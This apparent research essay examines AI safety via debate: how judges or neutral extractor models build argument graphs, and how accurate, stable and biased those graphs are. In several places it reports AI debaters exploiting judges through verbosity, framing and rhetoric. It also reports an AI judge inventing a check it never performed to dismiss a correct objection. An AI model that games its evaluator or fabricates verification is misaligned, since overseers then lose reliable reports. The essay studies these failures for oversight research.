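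A judge who builds the graph from scratch also doesn't depend on either debater's breakdown of the problem. This removes the advantage dishonest debaters gained by choosing the breakdown in the debates Barnes and colleagues ran.

These advantages depend on a judge who has the time and skill to draw a good graph and hasn't already been swayed by the debaters' prose.

### The flow in competitive debate

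Judges at American debating tournaments already draw something close to an argument graph, which debaters call a flow. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Big Questions Judge Training* tells judges to write the first speech down the margin, using a few words for each argument. Every later speech gets its own column. The judge writes each answer directly to the right of the argument it addresses, and leaves a blank if nobody answers. If a debater returns to the unanswered argument in a later speech, the judge draws an arrow across the blank to the new column.

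The textbook chapter *Flowing a Debate* gives an example about legalising cannabis. The affirmative side cites a survey to show that Americans want legalisation. The negative side replies that the study ignores harm to children, and this reply is written beside the survey in the next column. Its position shows which argument it answers, as an edge would in a graph. The negative side's last point, a proposal to study what happens in the states, answers nothing in the first column and gets its own row.

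On a flow of the bridge debate, Bob's objection would probably go beside the load test, which would mark it as an attack on the test. The flow wouldn't show how strong the objection is, or whether it denies the claim or only the inference from it. The judge has to work out both when deciding. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, judges stay silent during the round and then take a few minutes to look over the flow and pick a winner.

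The training guide *Flowing a Debate* calls keeping track of the arguments "serious multi-tasking". Judges can't write everything down, so the guide tells them not to try, and to pick out the main points from the speaker's "tone, inflection, and signaling". A debater's delivery therefore affects which claims they record.

Debaters take advantage of this by signposting. *Intermediate Debate Skills*, a lesson for students, advises them to name the argument they are answering so that the answer lines up with it on the flow. Judging advice from the NFHS, a national body for American high-school activities, recommends arranging the flow sheets to match the "road-maps" that debaters announce. A debater who signposts well therefore decides part of the graph, and the judge accepts it because it saves effort. This helps when the debater signposts honestly. But Alice could announce that she is answering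 Bob's point about the steel and then say only that the test took place and the bridge passed. A judge in a hurry might write this beside Bob's point and later wrongly believe that Alice had answered it.

The blanks have had a larger effect. McCordick (2017), a former high-school debater, explains that judges treated any unanswered argument as conceded, however silly it was. Debaters therefore tried to make more arguments than their opponents could answer, and some came to speak at over 300 words per minute, or 2,400 words in an eight-minute speech. In 1979 an executive of the company that sponsored the national league watched a championship debate and found it incomprehensible, so the league created a slower format. Debaters sped that up too. The league added another format in 2002, and McCordick reports that debaters were also speaking much faster in that one by 2017.

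College debate adapted differently. According to an account in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, its judges are all former debaters or coaches who have trained themselves to follow the fast speech. That may keep them from missing arguments, but an outsider can no longer check their work by listening to the debate.

AI debaters in training would have even more reason to exploit a judge's habits. In a comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, says that human debaters speak very fast and misuse buzzwords because judges reward it. He adds that something similar seems to happen in AI debate experiments. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had learned to win with long critiques. A word limit would shorten the speeches, but if the judge still counted every blank as a concession, a debater would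 gain by packing in as many brief arguments as possible.

### Repairing the graph with questions

A judge who may speak can simply ask Bob what his point about the steel was meant to attack.

Michael and colleagues allowed this kind of exchange in debates between people in 2023. They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the short passages they quoted. On each turn, the judge could write up to 750 characters to ask a question, explain their reading of the debate or tell a debater what still needed proof. Both debaters also saw the judge's current probabilities. A debater who noticed a misunderstanding could correct it in the next speech.

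Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% of cases when they instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges could ask questions in both settings, so the difference shows the value of an opponent rather than of the questions.

We learn more about what questions can fix from the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with one or more causes. The judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of them, misread the question in 17%, and stopped too soon in a third. Judges who stopped too soon did so either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to correct the judge's final reasoning.

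A judge who draws a graph can make the same mistakes. If the judge misses Bob's point, the bridge's final strength is 0.90, compared with 0.66 when the graph records the point as an attack on the test. The judge is unlikely to ask about an objection they never noticed. Showing the draft graph to both debaters before the verdict would partly address this, because Bob could point out the omission. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest guarding against hasty verdicts by adding a round after the first one or after any change of mind.

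Questions may help AI judges less. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. Those judges could see the whole problem and proposed answer, so they had less to ask about than someone who hadn't read the story.

When the judge asks a debater a question, the debater also gets another chance to frame the issue. Michael and colleagues warn that if a debate system has to clarify an ambiguous question with its user, the debaters could persuade the user to commit to a framing that leads to the wrong answer. Alice could do something similar when the judge asks her how the steel bears on the test.

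### Rhetoric that reaches the judge before the graph does

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much rhetoric can sway human judges, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters first presented facts from the story, then made their accusations and finally rebutted each other. They could interpret evidence but not invent it.

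The researchers made one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They used each technique sometimes on the culprit's side and sometimes on the innocent suspect's side, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. With two versions of every combination, there were 68 debates.

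The study recruited 400 people and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly. Across the four techniques, the rhetoric shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose a side about 17 points more often when it used the technique than when its opponent did, and the 8.6 figure is half that difference.

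| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged earlier information to exploit first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
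| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own, because only part of the sample saw each one. The results also can't show which technique is most effective.

The overall shift may be larger than unselected rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues chose debates for their effect. Before recruiting participants, they had six AI models judge every manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if the rhetoric moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they regenerated the rest. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever moves the judge, so the selected debates may be more relevant to AI safety than unselected ones. In the verbosity debates, the manipulated side also gave an additional reason, so participants may have been responding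 to content as well as length.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. The order of the speeches also mattered, although the study balanced it. Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second.

None of the participants drew a graph, so the study doesn't show that a judge's graph would be biased in the same way. But a judge has to read the prose first, and some of these techniques could easily carry over into the graph. The extra reason in a verbose speech would become an extra node. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with a base strength of 0.5 and one supporter at 0.6 ends at 0.80, and a second supporter at 0.6 raises it to 0.92. If one debater uses a straw man, the judge may write down the distorted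 version of the other's claim. A false dilemma can lead the judge to draw an argument against one suspect's guilt as support for the other's, even though a third person might have committed the crime.

Jargon should be easier to remove if the judge rewrites every claim in plain words. Drawing the graph might also make the judge slow down and look for the evidence behind each accusation. Of the 242 participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This correlation may only mean that people who reason well pay more attention to physical evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, though they haven't tested whether this would reduce the bias. A judge could make these assessments while drawing the graph.

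### Whether weak judges check what they write down

For large-scale training, the judge will probably be a weaker model, since people are slow and expensive. But Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Hearing from a single expert didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The accuracy of one AI judge, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after a debate.

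Human judges gained more from the arguments than GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2 already knew many of the answers and was far more accurate both before and after the debate. How much a judge improves may matter more than how accurate the judge is for drawing a graph, because the graph should represent the debate and not what the judge knew beforehand.

Carro and colleagues also show that a judge with no stake in the outcome may still be hard to persuade. In some experiments, they instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief did improve, from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge that responds as Claude Sonnet 4 did might read every argument and still draw the graph that fits its existing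 view.

Carro and colleagues found that combining several judges' answers helped with human judges but not with AI judges. When the human judges' answers were combined by vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Neither method produced a significant gain with three or seven AI judges. Verdicts are also much easier to combine than graphs, since two judges may divide the same speech into different claims.

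*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked more closely at what AI judges do with an argument. A stronger model proposed an answer to a problem, and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers that only the proposer had defended. The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require a model to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

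The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer for itself or only summarised what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (percentage points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
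|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge nearly always did its own checking. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking explains the difference. The size of the gain also depends partly on the prompt. With a simpler one, the first pair's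 gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a failure that is worrying for judge-built graphs. A program gave the right result for every input except zero, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of checks and wrote in the row for zero that the program handled this input as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

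The table looked careful, but the judge had made up the one entry that mattered. A judge could invent a claim in a graph in the same way, because a model can fill in every part of a required structure without checking any of it. This weakens the argument that drawing the graph forces the judge to understand the debate. The judges in the three successful pairs did much better, and Elasky and colleagues found that checking became more common as models became more capable. So the case for judge-built graphs is better when the judge is strong, although a strong judge also needs less help.

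### Mapping only the disputed part

Building a full graph takes a lot of work, even for a careful judge, who has to decide which pairs of claims are linked. Twelve claims form 66 pairs, and thirty claims, about the size of the partial trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for physics questions, form 435. Most pairs have no link, but a missing edge can change the verdict as easily as a wrong one. The judge also has to word and score the claims while following the debate. Michael, Liu, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues all studied judges who read prose and gave a verdict, so their results don't measure this extra load. A direct test would give the same debates to judges who draw a graph, judges who read a finished one and judges who read only the prose, and compare their time and accuracy.

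Defenders of judge-built graphs can reply that the judge needs to map only what the debaters dispute. Tournament judges already work somewhat like this. According to the NFHS, most judges won't decide a round on an objection the negative side never raised. In AI debate, a move-by-move exchange can also leave the judge with a single claim to check.

Elasky and colleagues give an example in which this worked. A program had to decide whether a tree diagram with a given number of nodes could have a given total, found by counting each node together with all the nodes below it and adding up the counts. The program accepted totals that were too small. When the weaker model judged alone, it worked through the sample cases, drew up a convincing table of checks and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that with three nodes the total must be at least 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The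 judge confirmed this and rejected the program. A graph of that dispute needs only a few nodes, such as the claim that the program is correct, the critic's claim about the minimum and the three-node case.

Longer exchanges added little in these experiments. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read only its opening statement or the rebuttals as well. At least for problems of this kind, the judge may need to map only one objection.

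But leaving undisputed claims out of the graph can reverse the verdict. Suppose Bob also claims that an inspection found cracks in the bridge, Alice never answers, and the claim has a strength of 0.7. The debaters dispute only the load test, and a graph of that dispute puts the bridge's safety at 0.66. Adding the cracks as an attack on the root lowers it to 0.31, because g becomes (1 − 0.7) − (1 − 0.32) = −0.38. The judge still has to include the cracks in the graph, but can spend less effort on them because Alice hasn't contested them.

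The judge also has to decide how to treat claims the opponent doesn't answer. Accepting them as true is reasonable if the opponent can spot false claims and has room to challenge them, but not if the speaker made forty claims and the opponent had space to answer five. A rule could limit the number of new claims in each turn. In another comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky proposes that debaters in a free-text debate make each argument either in their first speech or in direct response to something new, so that nobody can save a decisive objection for the last turn. For debates that move down a tree of claims, Elasky suggests that each new argument might have to contest the claim currently at the bottom, not one further up.

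Debating one claim at a time keeps the judge's map small only if the debaters agree on how the claims fit together. If Alice and Bob agree that the test took place and that the tested steel was a different grade, they may disagree only about whether the test still counts as evidence. They are then disputing the structure itself, and the judge has to decide how to draw it with little help from the points they agree on. With an obfuscated argument, even the honest debater can't tell the judge which step to map.

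## The case for a neutral extractor, and how accurate extraction is

A third model can draw the graph from the finished transcript. The debaters can then argue in ordinary prose, with as many words as each point needs. Bob can write that the difference in steel makes the load test uninformative but isn't itself a sign of danger, which is hard to express with arrows. The judge doesn't have to draw the graph and can concentrate on whether its claims are true.

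A neutral extractor also applies the same instructions to Alice's speeches and Bob's, and it gains nothing if either of them wins. Anyone who suspects favouritism can swap the two names in the transcript, run the extraction again and see whether the graph changes. A human judge can't repeat the reading like this because they would remember the first one.

Rerunning an extraction costs little. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and records the facts, legal sources and reasoning for each. Using DeepSeek V3, this cost about $0.0035 per judgment. At a similar price, extracting one debate a hundred times would cost about 35 cents.

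Researchers can also use one extractor for a large set of debates, so that differences between the graphs don't come from a change of extractor. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions in six languages, and a fifth model, Llama 4 Scout, extracted the arguments from every speech.

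These advantages matter only if the graph fairly represents what the debaters wrote.

### Extracting the bridge debate

A slightly longer version of the bridge debate shows how extraction works. Alice says, "The bridge is safe. It passed a load test in March." Bob replies, "That used a different grade of steel." Alice answers, "It still carried its full rated load under trial."

The extractor first finds the claims. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to put tags around each argument and leave the rest untagged. Here it would probably tag all four sentences. Lai's extractor instead divides each speech into one to four arguments. Most speeches had five sentences, and the extractor found between 3.8 and 3.9 arguments per speech on average, so the limit of four probably determined the number in many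 cases. If a debater made six points in one speech, an extractor with this limit would have to drop or combine some of them.

Next, the extractor rewords each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Bob's sentence becomes "The load test used a different grade of steel from the bridge's." The extractor added the last three words because Bob left the comparison unstated. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) describes a system for AI-generated debates that avoids such additions by instructing the extractor to copy each premise word for word and never to paraphrase or complete it. A graph could also store the rewording for reading, along with the original quotation so that readers can check it.

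Then the extractor merges duplicates. Alice's second and last sentences seem to describe the same test. If the extractor keeps them as separate points and Bob's point attacks only one, Alice again ends at 0.93 instead of 0.66.

One of the two common ways to find the edges is to compare the arguments in pairs, as Alfano and colleagues do. For each pair, a model gives probabilities for attack, support and no relation. The system draws an edge if the probability of attack, or of support, exceeds the other two combined by a set margin. The model would compare Bob's point with both the test and the root, so the point could end up attacking both, which is the only graph that leads to the conclusion that the bridge is unsafe.

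Pirozelli and colleagues start from the main conclusion (the root) instead. Their system finds the claims that support or attack it, then repeats the search for each claim found. It considers only claims it hasn't visited, which rules out edges between two claims on the same level. If the first search returns both the load test and Bob's point, Bob's point attacks the root and can't also attack the test, so the root ends at 0.60. An optional later step could identify the point as an undercut and move it to the inference. The search method can therefore affect where Bob's objection goes, even if the model interprets it equally well under both methods.

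The restriction to unvisited claims also keeps the graph acyclic, meaning no chain of edges leads back to where it started. DF-QuAD needs this because it starts from the outermost claims, and a loop has none. Alfano and colleagues prevent loops by letting each argument attack or support only earlier ones. But people often give a reason before the conclusion. If Alice had said "The bridge passed a load test, so it is safe", their rule would forbid the edge from the test to the root.

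In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem for root claims by exempting them. In their graphs of European Parliament debates, an argument from a speech can point to any proposal under debate, but only to earlier arguments from speeches. If a speaker gives a reason before the intermediate conclusion it supports, the graph would still lack the edge between them.

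Finally, each claim needs a base strength. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.2 to every argument from a speech, which treats all speakers alike but also gives a careful measurement the same strength as a guess. Alfano and colleagues ask a model for a score and then adjust it by how predictable the argument's words were, given the debate up to that point. They scale this predictability so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. The base strength is then

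score × (1 + predictability − average predictability)

with any result above 1 reduced to 1.

Suppose the model scores the load test at 0.8 and Bob's point at 0.6, as before. If the test's predictability is 0.2 above average and Bob's is 0.3 below, their base strengths become 0.96 and 0.42. DF-QuAD then gives the root a strength of 0.78, up from 0.66, with Bob's point still attacking the test. Bob's objection counts for less because his wording was unexpected, although a good objection may well be one that nobody expected.

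### Checking the graph against the transcript

If every node includes the passage it came from, a reader can check the graph without redrawing it. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who use a language model to analyse large collections of documents. The system keeps the extracted claims and links in a layer that nobody can edit during the analysis, and each node records its source. Users build their own arguments in a second layer, where they can mark a node as confirmed, questioned or rejected. The model can suggest changes to the second layer, but a person has to accept them. In a debate, this design would preserve both the extractor's mistakes and any corrections, so others could judge whether the corrections were fair.

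A simple program can do part of the checking. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, describe one that confirms that every node's text appears in the source and looks for missing fields, duplicate labels, cycles and links to nodes that don't exist. They compared it with a language model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test used 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs, and the researchers deliberately damaged copies of those graphs.

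The model detected 96–100% of the faults, depending on the type. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed between identical runs. The program made neither kind of mistake and took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that a program should check everything it can decide exactly and leave the rest to a model or a person.

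A program that matches quotations can't check whether a node in the graph preserves the meaning of the passage it quotes. The quotation "the bridge is safe" would pass even if the full sentence was "Nobody has shown that the bridge is safe." The program also can't detect an objection that the extractor left out, because there is no node to check.

It also can't detect a wrong edge between two accurate quotations. Suppose the extractor quotes both debaters accurately but records Alice's last sentence, about the full rated load, as an attack on Bob's point. The sentence doesn't answer Bob, who never denied that the test took place. If the sentence has a strength of 0.8, the wrong edge cuts the strength of Bob's point from 0.6 to 0.12 and raises the root's from 0.66 to 0.85.

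Cunningham and colleagues' examples include an edge that looks wrong in this way. One proposal asked the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme. Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the edges, marked the proposal as supported by a sentence about investing in education, research and innovation and creating "flexible yet regulated market conditions". The sentence fits the general theme, but it's hard to see how it supports continuing the programme.

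Bąba and Chudziak accept that no tool can decide exactly whether a link is logically right. A second model could review the links, but their reviewer had trouble with objections like Bob's. It wrongly objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an exception, meaning a premise that blocks an argument, and to 5.6% of the correct graphs without one. It sometimes treated the blocking premise as support.

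### How many edges extractors get right

Researchers usually measure extraction with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the extractor's edges that are in a reference graph drawn by people. Recall is the share of the reference graph's edges that the extractor found. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so a perfect match scores 1. If the reference has 10 edges and the extractor draws 12, of which 6 match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.55.

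In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave models the arguments of a debate in their original order and asked them to identify every attack and support between those arguments. An edge counted as correct only if both arguments and the label, attack or support, were right. The debates came from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* and from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against proposals. The table shows average F1 for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

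| Debate | Arguments | No worked example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, average of acts | | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

With examples, the models did much better on the short third act than on the two long ones. Without any, they did worst on the third act, so length can't be the only difficulty. The examples probably taught the models what the reference graphs' annotators counted as an edge. All three examples came from DebatePedia, and using three instead of one improved the results there but not on the play. An extractor may therefore need examples from the kind of debate it will read, and whoever chooses them gains some authority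 over the graph's structure.

Those four models date from 2024. The extraction studies published in 2026 mostly used models from 2025, and their results vary widely with the task.

In an earlier paper, *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), Bąba and Chudziak tested Gemini 2.5 models on labeling 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays as support, attack or no relation. In the best method, two copies of a model argued over the label whenever a first guess was uncertain, which happened for 14% of pairs. This method reached an average F1 of 0.585 across the three labels, with 0.630 for support and 0.427 for attack, though the attack score is rough because the test set had only 42 attacks. Arguing over every pair lowered the average to 0.561, below the 0.578 that a single stronger model achieved.

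Cunningham and colleagues' test is closer to what an extractor would face in a debate. It used 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, labelled by experts in EU politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right label for 74% of pairs and had an F1 of 0.78. The human coders agreed with one another 76.6% of the time before a third person settled their disagreements. A stronger model may not score much higher on this test, since many of the remaining "errors" could be on pairs where experts also disagree.

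Pirozelli and colleagues show how much a score can depend on how researchers count correct answers. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, their system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Where its graph and the textbook's had at least two claims in common, it linked them correctly 80.6% of the time. On student essays, its F1 for finding links was only 0.004, because the benchmark counted a link as wrong unless both claims started and ended exactly where the human annotator had marked them. When the researchers supplied the correct passages, F1 rose to 0.23 on the essays and to 0.52 on abstracts of medical trials, where the system beat the previous best.

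The 0.004 figure is far too low an estimate for a debate, where an extra word at the start or end of a claim hardly matters. The textbook result is probably too high, because those arguments averaged only 332 characters and the 80.6% leaves out claims the system missed. The parliamentary result may be the best guide, but there the model received the arguments ready-made. An extractor working from raw prose can also lose or distort a claim before it looks for edges.

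Models seem fairly good at recognising a direct reply. *GRASP* (2026) tested six models on material from a debating site, where people had written a counterpoint to each point. The models' scores for how strongly one argument attacks another identified which counterpoint belonged to which point. But a counterpoint written for one point is easier to place than an objection like Bob's, which bears on both a claim and what follows from it.

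### Whether a second run gives the same graph

Rerunning the extraction is useful as an audit only if we know how much the result normally varies. Piccioli and colleagues ran their system twice on 50 judgments, with the same prompts and the same settings, including those meant to make the output repeatable. An expert matched the legal issues from the two runs and found that only 30 of the 50 judgments had the same issues both times. Treating one run as the reference for the other gives an F1 of 0.783, compared with 0.881 between two human experts. Dividing a judgment into issues is a different task from drawing an argument graph, but both require deciding where one point ends and the next begins.

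*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that claim extraction was more stable on the written reasoning of AI models. It ran each extraction three times and measured the overlap between two runs as the number of claims in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.89 for reasoning by Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2. On the same measure, Piccioli and colleagues' two runs overlap by about 0.64.

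These figures cover claims or issues, not the edges between them. Pirozelli and colleagues found that the structure of their graphs varied considerably from run to run, and suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. In a debate, the most coherent graph may be one that leaves out an awkward objection, so it is safer to report how often each edge appears across runs. If Bob's point attacks only the test in nine runs out of ten, but also attacks the root in the tenth, readers learn that the verdict depends on a doubtful edge.

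However, agreement between runs doesn't show that a graph is right, because an extractor may overlook the same kind of objection every time.

### How an extractor can favour one side

Applying the same rule to both debaters can still favor one of them. An extractor that may only copy what the speakers wrote will leave Alice's unstated premise about the steel out of every graph, which helps whichever debater has more to hide. The alternative is to let the extractor fill gaps, as Pirozelli and colleagues do. Han and colleagues go further and let the models that build their graphs add reasons from their own knowledge. But then the graph may contain an argument that Bob never made and that Alice has had no chance to answer.

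Missed attacks are another source of bias. When one debater proposes an answer and the other only criticises it, most attacks come from the critic. If an extractor is worse at finding attacks than supports, as the results on student essays suggest, its graph will tend to favour the proposer. The effect should be smaller when each debater defends an answer and attacks the other's.

Shortening the text before extraction could make this worse. Cunningham and colleagues had models summarise parliamentary debates, then compared graphs of the summaries with graphs of the full debates. The summaries left out much of the opposition. In the full debate, the proposal about Better Regulation had a final strength of 0.47, meaning opposition slightly outweighed support. In the graph of Claude Haiku's summary, its strength was 0.89, with three supporting arguments and only one attack. Claude Sonnet's summary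 kept more of the attacks and gave 0.54. An extractor that merges claims or limits their number also shortens the debate, even if it doesn't summarise.

Clear signposting probably helps a debater too. Sanayei and colleagues asked models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength, then compared their rankings with those of a formula that used the true graph. With three worked examples, Llama 3 70B's rankings correlated at 0.45 with the formula's on DebatePedia. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the links between them, the correlation fell to 0.34, and on *Twelve Angry Men* it fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Ranking arguments isn't the same as drawing edges, but the drop suggests that the model partly relied on which argument came after which. If so, an extractor may be more likely to misplace a reply that comes three speeches after the claim it answers than an equally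 good one that directly follows the claim.

Swapping the debaters' names wouldn't reveal any of these biases, since they depend on what a debater writes. It also wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the extractor shares with the debaters. If all three are copies of a model that gives little weight to grades of steel, Bob may not press a point about them, and the extractor may treat it as an aside. If only Alice is a copy of the extractor, the extractor may follow her way of arguing more easily than Bob's, though none of these studies tested this.

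Using an extractor from a different developer should help, and running two allows a comparison. Lai's main finding was that debates in Chinese returned to earlier arguments more than debates in English did. Lai checked this by repeating the extraction for 30 motions with a second model, DeepSeek-Chat. The first extractor had failed to record how the evidence supported the claim more often in one language than in the other. With the second extractor, this imbalance almost disappeared, but the main finding held. Two extractors can therefore agree on an average over many debates but record the reasoning in a single debate differently. All of these errors occurred without anyone trying to mislead the extractor, and a debater who writes prose to mislead it could cause others.

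### Whether real disputes fit a graph

Even a perfect extractor would be of little use if disputes don't have the structure of a graph. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that they don't in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, published in May 2026. His example is that even if lockdowns hurt the economy, it doesn't follow that they are bad. Someone first has to estimate the economic damage, the other harms and the benefits, and decide how to weigh them. Another person may oppose lockdowns on civil-rights grounds whatever the harms and benefits. He thinks adding nodes makes the graph less misleading but also too complicated to help.

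Alexander also thinks people rarely disagree because one of them has a fact wrong or commits a fallacy that a map would expose. He describes a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for rapid change, while others distrust such arguments and expect slow change.

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, an organisation that maps public controversies. In the reply *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which Claude rewrote in Alexander's style, Joyce answers that the chain of further questions about lockdowns is the argument map. Each question becomes a node with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence and took about 8,000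 hours to make. The library's maps use more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable". Joyce says they are meant for people who need to understand a dispute, such as a council member about to vote, rather than the people arguing. But Joyce accepts that disagreements often depend on how people weigh different kinds of evidence.

Some of Alexander's objections matter less for AI debate. He doubts that people would want to argue through a map, but AI debaters argue because someone instructs them to, and with an extractor they don't have to use the map. He also complains that maps treat conclusions as if they followed with certainty, but a gradual semantics allows for degrees of strength.

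His point about weighing evidence is harder to answer. Alice and Bob could agree on every claim and edge in the bridge graph and still disagree about how much the steel matters. The root ends at 0.82 if Bob's point has a strength of 0.2, and at 0.54 if it has a strength of 0.9. Readers can't tell from the graph which strength is right, and the extractor may have chosen one without either debater having argued about it.

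Joyce would add the missing questions, such as how much weaker the bridge's steel is and how large a safety margin the engineers allowed. This makes the disagreement easier to see but gives the extractor more to get wrong. Models already confuse support, attack and no relation, and would probably make more mistakes with 20 kinds of link. A map the size of Diablo Canyon's contains about 17 million pairs of items. Joyce reports that AI now helps build maps ten times larger, but gives no figures for how often their links are right. If Alice and Bob never discuss the safety margin, the extractor has to leave it out or make up their positions on it.

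## Dividing the authority: who proposes, who contests and who decides

The debaters, the judge and an extractor can share the job of drawing the argument graph. One party can propose it, others can contest particular nodes and edges, and someone else can decide those disputes.

Debate is zero-sum, which is the best reason to expect this to work. If a mistake in the graph changes the verdict, one debater loses because of it and so wants to point it out. When an extractor leaves out Bob's point about the steel, the omission hurts Bob, so he has a reason to look for it and the judge doesn't have to search alone. This only helps if the harmed debater notices the mistake, can say where it is and has room to object.

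Any such arrangement also needs a default version of the graph, which stands if nobody objects. Whoever writes it keeps much of the authority over the graph's structure, because some mistakes will always go unchallenged.

### Each debater drafts and the opponent challenges

The debates that Barnes and colleagues ran between people already had much of this arrangement, since each side could object to the other's claims or structure. A debater who conceded an objection had to add it to their own argument. Adapted to argument graphs, the procedure could go as follows:

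1. Alice and Bob each submit a graph of their own case without seeing the other's.
2. Each marks the nodes and edges in the other's graph that they reject, and proposes changes.
3. The author of the graph accepts or contests each change.
4. The judge rules on the contested changes, and a formula such as DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

In the bridge debate, Alice submits the load test as support for the root claim that the bridge is safe. Bob asks to add his point about the steel, with one edge attacking the test and another attacking the root. Alice accepts the attack on the test but contests the attack on the root. The judge now only has to decide whether the steel counts against the bridge apart from its effect on the test. The root ends at 0.66 if it doesn't and 0.36 if it does.

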